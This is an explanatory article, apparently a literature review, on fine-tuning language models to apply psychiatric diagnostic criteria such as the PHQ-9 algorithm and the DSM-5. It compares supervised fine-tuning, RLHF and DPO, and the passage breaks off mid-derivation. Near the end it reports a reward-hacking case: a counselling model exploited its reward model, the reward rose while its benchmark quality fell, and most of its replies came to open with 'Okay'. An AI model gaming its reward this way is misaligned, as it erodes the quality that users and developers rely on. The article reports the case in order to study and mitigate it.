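# Fine-tuning language models to follow clinical diagnostic criteria: supervised and preference-based methods compared

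## Diagnostic criteria as procedures, and what it means for a model to follow them

Diagnostic criteria specify which symptoms a patient must have, how many, for how long, and which other explanations the clinician must rule out before making a diagnosis. Psychiatry relies on them heavily because for most mental disorders no blood test or scan can establish the diagnosis, and the evidence is mostly what the patient reports and the clinician observes. Clinicians apply the criteria through questionnaires, interviews and guideline flowcharts, which specify what to ask, in what order, and what threshold the answers must meet.

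Researchers are trying to get language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to carry out these procedures. The simplest way is to write the criteria into the model's instructions. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on worked answers, on comparisons between answers, or on scores that a program computes from the criteria. These methods need different input from clinicians. They can also train different behaviour, since a model can follow a procedure badly and still name the right disorder.

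### The form of the criteria

The standard American source is the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, now in its fifth edition (DSM-5). Many of its entries require a minimum number of symptoms from a list, including one from a core set, for a minimum period, and specify exclusions. *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Major Depressive Episode/Disorder Comparison* (2016), a table from SAMHSA, the US government's mental health services agency, lists nine symptoms for major depression: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, change in weight or appetite, disturbed sleep, slowed or agitated movement, fatigue, worthlessness or excessive guilt, trouble thinking or concentrating, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. The patient must have at least five over the same two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest or pleasure. The symptoms must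 also cause significant distress or impairment. The clinician must rule out a drug or medical condition as the cause, any past manic or hypomanic episode (which would point to bipolar disorder), and a psychotic disorder that explains the symptoms better.

The criteria for generalized anxiety disorder are structured like those for depression but have different thresholds. According to SAMHSA's *DSM-IV to DSM-5 Generalized Anxiety Disorder Comparison* (2016), the diagnosis requires excessive worry on more days than not for at least six months, difficulty controlling the worry, and three of six accompanying symptoms: restlessness, fatigue, poor concentration, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep. It also has impairment and exclusion criteria.

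The clauses of diagnostic criteria require different kinds of evidence. A patient can report bad sleep on a form, but it takes further questions, and sometimes a test, to determine whether an underactive thyroid explains the fatigue or whether a few weeks of high energy ten years ago amounted to hypomania. The procedure is to gather this evidence clause by clause.

### One set of answers, two rules

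The PHQ-9, or Patient Health Questionnaire, gathers part of the evidence for depression. It has nine items, one for each DSM symptom, and the patient rates how often each has occurred over the past two weeks: not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, tested it on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynecology clinics. For 580 of the primary care patients, a mental health professional who had not seen the answers also conducted a diagnostic interview by telephone.

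Clinicians can read a completed form by either of two rules:

- The cut-off: the nine scores sum to 10 or more.
- The diagnostic algorithm: item 1 or item 2 scores at least 2, and at least five of the nine criteria are present. Items 1 to 8 count as present from a score of 2, and item 9, on thoughts of death or self-harm, counts from a score of 1.

Here is a form on which the two disagree.

| Item | Score | Present under the algorithm? |
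|---|---|---|
| 1. Little interest or pleasure (core) | 1 | No |
| 2. Low mood or hopelessness (core) | 1 | No |
| 3. Sleep | 3 | Yes |
| 4. Low energy | 3 | Yes |
| 5. Appetite | 2 | Yes |
| 6. Feeling like a failure | 1 | No |
| 7. Concentration | 1 | No |
| 8. Slowed or restless movement | 0 | No |
| 9. Thoughts of death or self-harm | 0 | No |
| Total | 12 | 3 present, neither of them core |

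The total of 12 passes the cut-off, but the form meets only three criteria when the algorithm requires five, and none of the three is a core symptom. The form also does not qualify for the milder category of "other depression", which requires two to four criteria, including a core symptom.

The two rules serve different purposes. In the interviewed sample, the cut-off correctly identified 88% of patients with major depression (its sensitivity) and 88% of those without it (its specificity). The algorithm's figures were 73% and 94%. Later studies found the same trade-off, often with a larger loss of sensitivity. Among 730 heart patients in *Detecting Depression in Patients with Coronary Heart Disease*, the cut-off of 10 caught 84% of cases and the algorithm 59%. In a Spanish primary care study, *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression* (2023), the algorithm caught 49%.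 *The Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Algorithm for Screening*, a pooled analysis of individual patients' data, compared the two approaches directly and concluded that the cut-off was the better option for detection, as Medical Xpress (2020) reported.

For the patient in the table, a score of 12 is weak evidence of major depression. Kroenke and colleagues call the range from 10 to 14 a gray zone. Of the 48 interviewed patients who scored in it, 8 had major depression, 17 had another depressive disorder and 23 had none. The sensible next step is to talk with a clinician. A model that made a diagnosis from this score would be using a screening rule to answer a diagnostic question.

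The two rules can disagree much more sharply than this. A patient who scores 1 on both core items and 3 on everything else has a total of 23, in the "severe" band, but does not satisfy the algorithm. Conversely, a patient who scores 2 on four items (one of them core), 1 on item 9 and 0 on the rest satisfies the algorithm with a total of 9, below the cut-off. Such forms are probably rare, but they make good test cases because a model that has only learned that high totals indicate depression will agree with the algorithm on most patients but misclassify these.

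The PHQ-9 algorithm is looser than the DSM. The DSM text, reproduced in the sheet *Major Depressive Disorder*, requires depressed mood "most of the day, nearly every day". When Kroenke and colleagues required "nearly every day" on the questionnaire, it detected only 37% of cases, so they lowered the threshold to "more than half the days". Partly for this reason, Kroenke and Spitzer (2002), in a second article titled *The PHQ-9*, call its diagnoses provisional.

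The developers' manual, the Joint Commission's *Instructions for Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ) and GAD-7 Measures*, shows how a provisional diagnosis becomes final. In its example, a 43-year-old woman complains of a month of fatigue. Her PHQ answers total 16, with five criteria present and loss of interest nearly every day, which establishes a major depressive *syndrome*. The diagnosis becomes major depressive *disorder* only after a physician has asked about past mania, physical illness, medication and other drugs, and normal bereavement, and found that none of them explains her symptoms. The bereavement question comes from DSM-IV, and DSM-5 dropped that exclusion, so a model that learned its procedure from this manual would follow an older edition of the criteria.

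The GAD-7, the matching scale for anxiety, corresponds less closely to its diagnosis. *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) presents seven items with the same four answers, for a total between 0 and 21. A cut-off of 10 identified 89% of the patients whom an interviewer had diagnosed with the disorder and correctly excluded 82% of the others, but only 29% of the interviewed patients at or above the cut-off had the disorder. The scale covers two weeks, whereas the diagnosis requires six months of symptoms. Of 433 patients who scored 10 or more, 67% had had symptoms that long. The scale also has no item on fatigue, concentration or sleep, so it can't be used to determine whether a patient has at least three of the six accompanying symptoms. A model that administers the GAD-7 perfectly has therefore only screened the patient, and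 it must ask several more questions to apply the DSM-5.

### Label, criterion and path

A model's assessment of a patient can be right or wrong in its label (the final diagnosis or decision), its criterion findings (whether each criterion is present or absent), and its path (what the model asked, in what order, and whether it left out anything the procedure requires). Outcome accuracy is how often the label matches the reference answer. Procedure adherence is how closely the model follows the procedure in asking, checking and concluding, whether or not its final answer is right.

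Suppose a model wrongly marks poor concentration as present for the patient with 12 points. It counts four criteria instead of three, but still finds no core symptom and correctly concludes that the answers do not meet the algorithm. A month later, the patient's low mood has risen to "more than half the days" and nothing else has changed. The patient now meets four criteria, including a core symptom, which the algorithm classifies as "other depression". The model repeats its error, counts five, and reports major depression.

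A model can also assign the wrong label after identifying the findings correctly. For example, it might correctly list sleep, energy and appetite symptoms as present and both core symptoms as absent, add the scores to 12, and then report major depression because 12 is above 10. The error is in applying the score cutoff instead of the rule that requires at least one core symptom.

Errors of path are harder to see. Suppose a model reads the 43-year-old woman's form and reports major depressive disorder without asking about mania or medication. All nine findings and the label are correct, because in her case the physician's questions turned up nothing. The next patient with identical answers may have had a manic episode at 25, and the model will give that patient the same diagnosis. A model can also ask everything in the right order but misjudge an answer. If a patient reports sleeping badly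 "most nights this week" and well the week before, that is at most seven nights in fourteen and scores a 1. A model that records a 2 has made an error of finding, which changes the diagnosis if the patient meets four other criteria.

A model that never asked item 9, the question about suicide, would lose almost no outcome accuracy, so a label score would reveal little about the missing step. Kroenke and Spitzer compared totals with and without the item in 3,000 primary care patients and found that they identified major depression almost equally well. At the cut-off of 10, sensitivity was above 99% for both, and specificity was 92% for the eight-item total and 91% for the nine-item total. (These figures are higher than those from the interviews, apparently because the reference here was the questionnaire's own classification.) But the model would miss the patients for whom the question matters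 most. According to the Joint Commission manual, a final decision about a patient's risk of self-harm requires a clinical interview, so any answer above "not at all" should lead to one. Kroenke and Spitzer also note that nearly half of people who die by suicide have had contact with a primary care provider within the month before.

The order of the steps also matters, except when the form is already complete. The Georgia Department of Human Services' *The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* sets out the algorithm with the two core items first and the count of five second, but reversing these steps would give the same verdict. In a live assessment, however, early answers determine which questions the patient is asked. Some clinics begin with the PHQ-2, which has only the two core items, and continue to the full questionnaire only if the patient scores 3 or more. The patient in the table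 scores 2 on those items, so the assessment would end before anyone asked about sleep, energy or appetite. The same patient meets the criteria on the full questionnaire but is screened out when the PHQ-2 comes first, so a judgement that a model "followed the procedure" is meaningless unless it specifies which one.

Labels depend on the reference in a similar way. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* (2025) summarises a pooled analysis of about 44,500 people in which the same questionnaire, with a cut-off of 10, had a sensitivity of 88% against semi-structured interviews, where the interviewer can probe, and between 67% and 75% against fully structured ones. A model's outcome accuracy can likewise shift when researchers change the interview used to determine the right answers.

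### Prompting and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that has learned the relationships between words from large amounts of text. Its output depends on its weights (the billions of numbers set by training) and on the prompt (the instructions and material a user gives it). Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. A clinic can paste the nine criteria, the algorithm and the exclusions into a prompt, add a few worked cases, and ask the model to go through the criteria one at a time. *Large language models for disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that over 60% of the studies it reviewed relied on prompts. Some researchers also have a program retrieve the relevant guideline text and add it to the prompt.

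Fine-tuning changes the weights, by training the model further on a smaller set of data from the task. Four methods matter here:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce reference answers to given inputs, such as a clinician's finished assessment of a transcript.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to people's comparisons between answers, so that it can give any answer a score, and then trains the language model to score well.
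- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on preference pairs, each consisting of a chosen and a rejected answer to the same input, with no separate reward model.
- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores several sampled answers to one input, for instance with a program that checks them against the criteria, and reinforces those above the group's average.

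Fine-tuning takes more resources than writing a prompt and does not always work better. Roy, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring The Potential of Large Language Models for Assisting with Mental Health*, tried both on the PHQ-9, asking models to find the passages in social media posts that correspond to each symptom. The prompted models' choice matched the top passage in the reference 83% to 92% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the fine-tuned model. MentaLLaMA, the specialised model they started from, often failed to do the task and repeated its input instead.

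The comparison is not clean. None of the prompted models had the same base model as the fine-tuned one. The reference answers were GPT-4o outputs that three clinicians had accepted, and the prompted models received the same style of prompt that had produced those outputs, which probably helped them. The task also covers only criterion findings. Because the inputs are social media posts, with no one to answer follow-up questions, the experiment does not test whether either kind of model would ask them. Still, Roy and colleagues describe fine-tuning as highly challenging and resource-intensive, and a clinic should expect the same.

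The usual candidate for fine-tuning is an open model, one whose weights anyone can download and run. A clinic can run it on its own computers, so transcripts of psychiatric interviews never reach an outside company. The model also stays the same until the clinic changes it. A company that hosts a model may update or retire it, and a clinic that has spent months testing the old version then has to test again. These are good reasons to run a model locally, but they don't justify fine-tuning it, because a clinic can prompt a local model just as it can prompt a hosted one.

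The case for training depends on where prompting falls short. Models small enough to run on a clinic's hardware tend to follow long instructions less reliably, and real protocols are long. For example, a clinic may screen at 8 instead of 10 (the Spanish study found 8 the best cut-off for its patients), begin with the PHQ-2, and require a nurse to call the same day if item 9 is above zero. Some of what clinicians know is also hard to write as an instruction, such as how to score "I sleep, but it doesn't do anything for me". Several hundred examples may convey it better than another page of rules. This has to be tested for each model and protocol by comparing the fine-tuned model with the same model given a carefully written prompt.

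But criteria change, and a clinic can edit a prompt in minutes. In January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposed a manual that assesses contextual factors, biological factors, diagnoses at varying levels of specificity, and symptoms that cut across disorders. WBHM (2026) reported that the next edition is to be an online "living document", with no firm timeline. A model fine-tuned to require five of nine symptoms may keep applying that rule after it has changed. One way around this is to keep the criteria in the prompt and fine-tune the model to apply whatever criteria it finds there. The training cases would then have to include altered criteria, with different symptom counts and core symptoms, because a model trained only on the current rule can learn to apply it without reading the prompt.

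## Supervised fine-tuning on diagnostic criteria

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest of the four methods because it needs only a set of cases with reference answers that clinicians have written or checked. Developers who plan to use the other methods usually start with SFT, because preference training normally starts from an SFT model.

### The training example

An example pairs an input with a reference answer, and for a diagnostic task the answer can contain much more than the diagnosis. Here is how one might look for the patient who scored 12 on the PHQ-9:

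- Case: the text of the PHQ-9 algorithm and the patient's nine answers (1, 1, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0).
- Criterion findings: sleep, energy and appetite symptoms present, the other six criteria absent.
- Rationale: three criteria are present and the algorithm requires five. Neither core item scores 2. A total of 12 is in the gray zone, so a clinician should interview the patient.
- Diagnosis: the answers do not meet the algorithm for major depression.

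The case is the prompt, and the model learns to write the findings, rationale and diagnosis in response. Developers can also train on the diagnosis alone. This costs less because clinical records already contain diagnoses, but the model can then match the reference answers without counting how many criteria the patient meets.

A rationale helps only if it applies the criteria correctly. In *Standardization of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2025) give a training example in which a patient has flashbacks of an accident and avoids driving and loud noises. The reference rationale matches these to two groups of symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), intrusion and avoidance. It states that the conversation does not fully cover the other two groups, heightened arousal and negative changes in thinking or mood, but still concludes that the patient has PTSD. The DSM-5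 requires symptoms from all four groups, lasting more than a month, and the doctor asked only about avoidance. A model that learns to imitate this rationale will learn to diagnose PTSD without establishing that the patient has symptoms from all four groups.

### The loss

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The SFT loss, which Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write out in full, measures how improbable the model finds the reference answer. For one example it is:

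loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the case, yₜ is the token at position t of the reference answer, and P is the model's probability for that token given the case and the earlier reference tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, one with 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss, a few examples at a time, and usually goes through the whole set several times.

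Developers normally calculate the training loss only on the response tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model's job is to answer the prompt, and that training it to predict the prompt wastes effort and can lead it to memorise prompts. However, *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that models trained this way came to assign lower probabilities to the prompts. It suggests that this may weaken the models' grasp of instructions, which would be a serious problem for a model that has to read its diagnostic criteria from the prompt. The paper proposes weighting prompt and response tokens separately.

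Standard SFT weights all response tokens equally. If every token had the same loss, a 5-token diagnosis with a 200-token rationale would contribute about 2% of the total. In practice, the loss varies between tokens. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) found that a small share of tokens accounts for much of the loss, and that the most frequent of these are words that mark a turn in the reasoning. If the diagnosis tokens had an average loss of 1.5 and the rationale tokens 0.3, the diagnosis would contribute 11%. However, once a model has written "Major", the words "Depressive Disorder" follow almost automatically, so a single token may determine the entire diagnosis.

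The loss is a poor measure of diagnostic skill because the rationale has many more tokens than the diagnosis. A developer watching the loss curve could easily mistake learning the clinicians' phrasing for learning to diagnose. For example, if the model picks up that phrasing and its loss on each of the 200 rationale tokens falls by 0.05, the total loss falls by 10. Raising the probability of the correct diagnosis from 50% to 99% lowers the total by only 0.7.

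Shi and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance. They trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Training on the final answer alone improved accuracy in four of the five, but the models often stopped following the required format. On one set of maths problems, the largest model kept to the format 99.8% of the time after training on whole responses and 59.1% after training on answers alone. The team then trained models first on the whole response and afterwards on the final answer only. For the largest model, this raised a combined score for accuracy and format from 0.77 under ordinary SFT to 0.84. For one of the 3-billion-parameter models, the score rose only from 0.69 to 0.70.

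A clinical version could give extra weight to the criterion findings and the diagnosis, since clinicians would want to check both. But none of these problems were medical, so the method would need testing on diagnostic cases.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes a great deal of memory when a model has billions of them. Most projects use low-rank adaptation instead. *LoRA* (2021) introduced this method, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of the model's weight matrices. A matrix W₀ becomes:

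W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The rank r is a small number, such as 8 or 16. Training changes only B and A, which contain r × (m + n) numbers, as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. On GPT-3, an early model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory by a factor of three. In the original tests, it performed as well as or better than full fine-tuning on all four models.

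Developers often save more memory by storing the frozen weights at 4-bit precision. In *Train the Trainers*, Yarlagadda, Bandara and colleagues (2026) used both adapters and 4-bit weights to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on psychiatric conversations for a US Army peer-support project. They trained 0.53% of the parameters in about eight minutes on a single data-centre processor. With runs that short, a hospital could train a separate adapter for each of its protocols, although most of the effort would go into producing enough correct examples.

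### What imitation teaches and what it leaves out

SFT is good at teaching format and vocabulary. Bandara and colleagues show Llama-3's answers to one short conversation before and after fine-tuning. The patient has felt down for weeks, no longer enjoys anything, can't sleep and has lost her appetite. Before fine-tuning, the model quoted the rule requiring five symptoms, listed the four it had found, and called major depression "a strong contender". After fine-tuning, it wrote only "Major Depressive Disorder - DSM-5 296.21".

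Bandara and colleagues count this as a gain in precision. The answer's format did improve, since it now matches the reference, but the answer is procedurally worse. The patient has four symptoms and the rule requires five. A clinician could have spotted the shortfall in the longer answer but has nothing to check in the shorter one. The code 296.21 also means a single, mild episode, though the doctor had not asked about severity or earlier episodes.

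SFT can also teach explicit rules if the reference answers include each step, and researchers have trained models this way on guideline flows and on guidelines in executable form. In the answer "core symptoms 0 of 2, total 3 of 9, not met", the verdict follows from the counts, so a model can lower its loss by learning the rule. The training set must then include forms for which the cut-off and the algorithm give different verdicts. Otherwise, a model that only adds up the scores can reach the same loss on the verdict.

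But SFT never labels a wrong answer as wrong. The gradient in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that each training step raises the score of the reference token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the reference verdict for the patient with 12 points is "unmet", and the model gives "unmet" a probability of 60%, "met" 30% and "unfulfilled" 10%. Training lowers the scores of both alternatives, and it lowers "met" more only because "met" was more probable. The loss does not distinguish "met", which is a misdiagnosis, from "unfulfilled", which is a synonym for the correct verdict.

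In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) tested Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. SFT on 6,615 questions with their correct answers raised its accuracy from 60% to 66%. The training made correct answers more probable but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. They then trained a second adapter on wrong answers only, and chose the option that the adapter trained on correct answers favoured most relative to the second. Accuracy rose to 81%, with a sharp jump after a few hundred wrong answers. Plausible wrong answers helped most, but even answers from an unrelated test raised accuracy to 70%.

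The set-up can only choose among given options and can't write an assessment, and school science is very different from psychiatry. But diagnosis also has many plausible wrong answers, such as major depression for a patient who has only four symptoms when the diagnosis requires five, or for a depressed patient who has had a hypomanic episode.

Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't train the model to detect or correct its own errors. During training, the model always continues from the reference answer's earlier tokens, but in use it continues from tokens it generated itself. If it wrongly marks poor concentration as present, it has to continue from an error that no reference answer contains.

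A reference answer also gives only one path through the case. A clinician might reasonably ask about sleep or mood first, but the loss penalises the order the reference did not use. A transcript also records only one patient's replies. If she says she has never had a manic episode, the example doesn't show what to ask a patient who says she has. More transcripts will cover more of the possible replies, but a model that learns to diagnose from finished transcripts never has to choose the next question. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes an alternative in which a model conducts simulated psychiatric interviews and learns by reinforcement from scores for accuracy, communication and safety.

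Training on medical text can make a model worse at psychiatric diagnosis. In *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026), the medical model ClinicalGPT-R1 assigned 36.1% of cases to the right diagnostic category, compared with 47.5% for its general-purpose base model.

### DiagnosticLlama

Roy and colleagues, whose PHQ-9 comparison favoured prompting, started from PRIMATE, a public collection of social media posts with a yes/no label for each PHQ-9 symptom. Some of these labels are wrong. They made the reference answers by giving GPT-4o a worked example and asking it to copy out the sentences that showed each symptom, and kept only the outputs that three clinicians from an Indian counselling charity accepted. They repeated the process for the GAD-7.

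The clinicians' agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.74 for the PHQ-9 and 0.72 for the GAD-7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they were judging GPT-4o's choices, and clinicians who started from the bare posts might have marked different sentences. The worked example in the prompt shows this risk. Its evidence for tiredness or low energy is "I feel like I'm not progressing anywhere in life being in service", which is a complaint about a military career. The reference sets were also small, with the released GPT-4o data covering 40 posts for the PHQ-9 and 17 for the GAD-7.

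The team built the fine-tuned model, DiagnosticLlama, by training MentaLLaMA further on PRIMATE with AutoTrain, a tool that requires no programming. MentaLLaMA's developers had already trained it on 105,000 mental health examples. To score each model, the team ranked its selected passages by similarity to the symptom and checked whether these matched the top passages in the reference.

| Model | Method | Match with the top-ranked passage | Match among the first few |
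|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Prompted | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Prompted | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Prompted | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted | 83% | 88% |
| DiagnosticLlama | Fine-tuned | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| MentaLLaMA | Prompted | No result | No result |

Several of the results are missing or inconsistent. MentaLLaMA has no ranking scores because it repeated its input, but a different table lists its accuracy as 0.82. DiagnosticLlama has ranking scores but no accuracy, precision or recall. The only sample of its output is a list of nine yes/no answers without passages, so it is unclear what the researchers ranked. If they trained it on PRIMATE's yes/no labels, the test required a different format from its training data. The two open models' GAD-7 scores are identical to their PHQ-9 scores, which suggests a copying error.

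Some of the F1 scores can't be right either. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), where precision is the share of a model's positive findings that are correct and recall is the share of true findings that it detects. For GPT-4o-mini on the PHQ-9, a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.98 give an F1 of 0.97, but the table has 0.92. For MentaLLaMA, 0.83 and 0.63 give 0.72, but the table has 0.75. Averaging separate scores for each symptom can make F1 slightly lower than the formula gives, but not as low as 0.92, and it can't make F1 higher.

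Roy and colleagues tested one attempt at SFT, using an off-the-shelf tool on a base model that couldn't do the task. They also name RLHF and DPO as ways to fine-tune a model on diagnostic procedures, but they ran neither. Their result is a reason for caution about that approach to SFT, but it provides little evidence about how SFT would perform with a stronger base model and training examples that match the test.

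### Models trained on DSM-5-labelled conversations

Overlapping teams from Old Dominion University and US Army medical centres have published three systems trained on conversations labelled with DSM-5 diagnoses. For the first, Bandara and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 on about 2,000 records, each containing a conversation, the doctor's reasoning and a diagnosis. Each model in this "consortium" proposes a diagnosis, then gpt-oss, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, compares the proposals and gives the final diagnosis.

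The team set aside a sixth of the records for testing but reports no accuracy on them. The evidence consists of loss curves and a handful of before-and-after examples. In one example, the conversation about flashbacks and driving, Llama-3 and Mistral answered PTSD and Qwen2 answered "Unknown". The reasoning model chose PTSD as the likelier diagnosis, although its output noted that the conversation gave no time frame. "Unknown" was the better answer because the doctor had not asked about half the symptom groups. This conversation is also the paper's sample of training data, so the models may already have seen the reference answer. Voting can correct an error by one model, but it offers little protection against an error that all three learned from the same examples.

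Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI*, moved the design onto a phone so that patients' words never have to leave the device. They fine-tuned three smaller models, Gemma, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2, on a public set of 500 conversations, split into about 333 for training, 83 for validation and 84 for testing, although elsewhere in the paper the training set has about 2,000 records. The reference answer is only the diagnosis and its code, but in use the app also asks each model for a confidence score and a list of supporting symptoms. A program then weights the models' votes by confidence and checks whether the symptoms that at least two models cite reach the DSM-5 minimum.

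Having a program count the symptoms is sensible because it applies the threshold the same way every time, but the count depends on symptom lists that the models were not fine-tuned to write. The paper claims accuracy comparable to that of the earlier system but measures only response time, which was about 8 seconds on the phone and 3 seconds for a cloud model in a single demonstration.

Only the third system has a test score. Yarlagadda and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 400 conversations, most or all of them synthetic, and tested it on 50 others.

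| Disorder | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Bipolar I disorder | 14 of 14 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 13 of 13 |
| Panic disorder | 8 of 8 |
| Major depressive disorder | 5 of 8 |
| PTSD | 4 of 7 |
| Total | 44 of 50 (88%) |

The numbers are imprecise because there are so few cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 76% to 94% for the total and 31% to 86% for depression. Yarlagadda and colleagues also give no score for the model before fine-tuning on the same 50 conversations, so the 88% can't be credited to fine-tuning. That model might have scored nearly as well with a good prompt.

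Their validation loss was still about 1.2 per token after training. A model that picks the right label 88% of the time should have a much lower loss on the labels, so the training loss probably included the text of the conversations too. A conversation has several hundred tokens or more and a label has perhaps fifteen, so the diagnosis would have contributed between 1% and 3% of the loss, even though the training examples contained no rationale.

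The test shows that a small model can sort conversations into five categories when a language model wrote most of the conversations to fit the criteria. It can't measure how often the model would diagnose a healthy person, because every conversation in the set represents one of the five disorders. That error is common in real interviews. In *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk*, the best prompted model read interview transcripts from 373 people and identified 93% of those at high risk of psychosis, but it correctly ruled out high risk for only 58% of the others. Most errors came from treating ordinary experiences as symptoms, and results varied between sites.

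Patients with two disorders are also missing, although *From Medical Records to Diagnostic Dialogues* (2025) now covers them with a dataset of 3,000 synthetic dialogues. A test with five labels is also easy. In *MentalSeek-Dx*, the best model identified the right broad category in 83% of cases but the right disorder in only 53%. *MentalBench* (2026), which covers 23 disorders, found that leading models knew the DSM-5 well but that their confidence was poorly calibrated when disorders shared symptoms.

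Researchers can check the symptoms behind a label only by scoring each item separately. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* did this with 100 items and three simulated interviews. GPT-5.1, without any fine-tuning, agreed with an expert panel on 72% of the items, a higher score than nearly two-thirds of the 108 early-career clinicians in the study. Its accuracy was 81% for the depression interview but only 60% for the schizophrenia one. None of the Army-linked systems has been tested this way. Weber, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) built a fine-tuned model around individual symptoms, which makes such scoring possible, in *Using a fine-tuned large language model for symptom-based depression evaluation*.

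Finally, all three systems diagnose from conversations in which a doctor has already asked the questions, so their tests can't measure how well a model would gather the evidence itself. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had models interview people in 101 sessions. Two psychologists rated the quality of the interviews and formed their own diagnostic hypotheses from the transcripts, without seeing the models' reports or knowing which version had conducted each interview. By rating the interviews, researchers can catch a model that names the right disorder without asking about mania.

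## How RLHF and DPO learn from comparisons

Preference training, unlike supervised fine-tuning, labels wrong answers as wrong. In a preference pair for the 43-year-old woman with a PHQ-9 total of 16, the chosen answer might ask about past mania and medication before naming a disorder, while the rejected answer diagnoses major depressive disorder without asking.

RLHF fits a reward model to comparison pairs, while DPO learns from them without one. Both methods start from the same mathematical objective, but they can fail in different ways.

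### Fitting a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, also set out the usual RLHF procedure. It starts from an SFT model and continues in four steps:

1. The SFT model writes two or more answers to each case.
2. People compare the answers and mark the better one.
3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

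The reward model is often a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. Raters give choices, though, and not numbers, so developers need a formula that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

Pr(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. An answer one point ahead has a 73% chance, and one two points ahead has an 88% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to the reward of every answer for a case would not change them.

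The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores two points lower.

### Maximising the reward

In the last step, the language model writes answers to new cases and training adjusts its weights to maximise the average of:

r(x, y) − β log( P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) )

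P is the probability of answer y to case x under the model in training, and P_ref is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average of the log ratio, log(P/P_ref), is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. For example, if an answer has a reward of 2.0 and is 20 times as probable as under the reference model, then with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, and the net reward is about 1.7.

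The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those raters compared. The penalty also keeps the language model from giving nearly the same high-scoring answer every time.

The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that PPO also needs a critic, another model that estimates the expected reward. Developers therefore have to run four models at once: the one in training, the reference, the reward model and the critic (which GRPO omits).

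A reward model only approximates the raters' judgement, and long training can exploit its errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives a mental-health example from Sword Health, a digital health company. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to preferences derived from clinical psychologists' annotations, then used it to train a 35-billion-parameter model to write a counsellor's next reply. The reward kept rising over 200 training steps, but the model's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

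One symptom was that the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A single reply that starts this way is harmless, and a reward model that scores replies separately can't detect that most of them start alike. To fix this, the team had another language model look for such habits every five steps and write penalties for them. With the penalties, the model being trained finished at 3.80.

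### Deriving DPO

Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known solution. For any reward r, the best possible model is:

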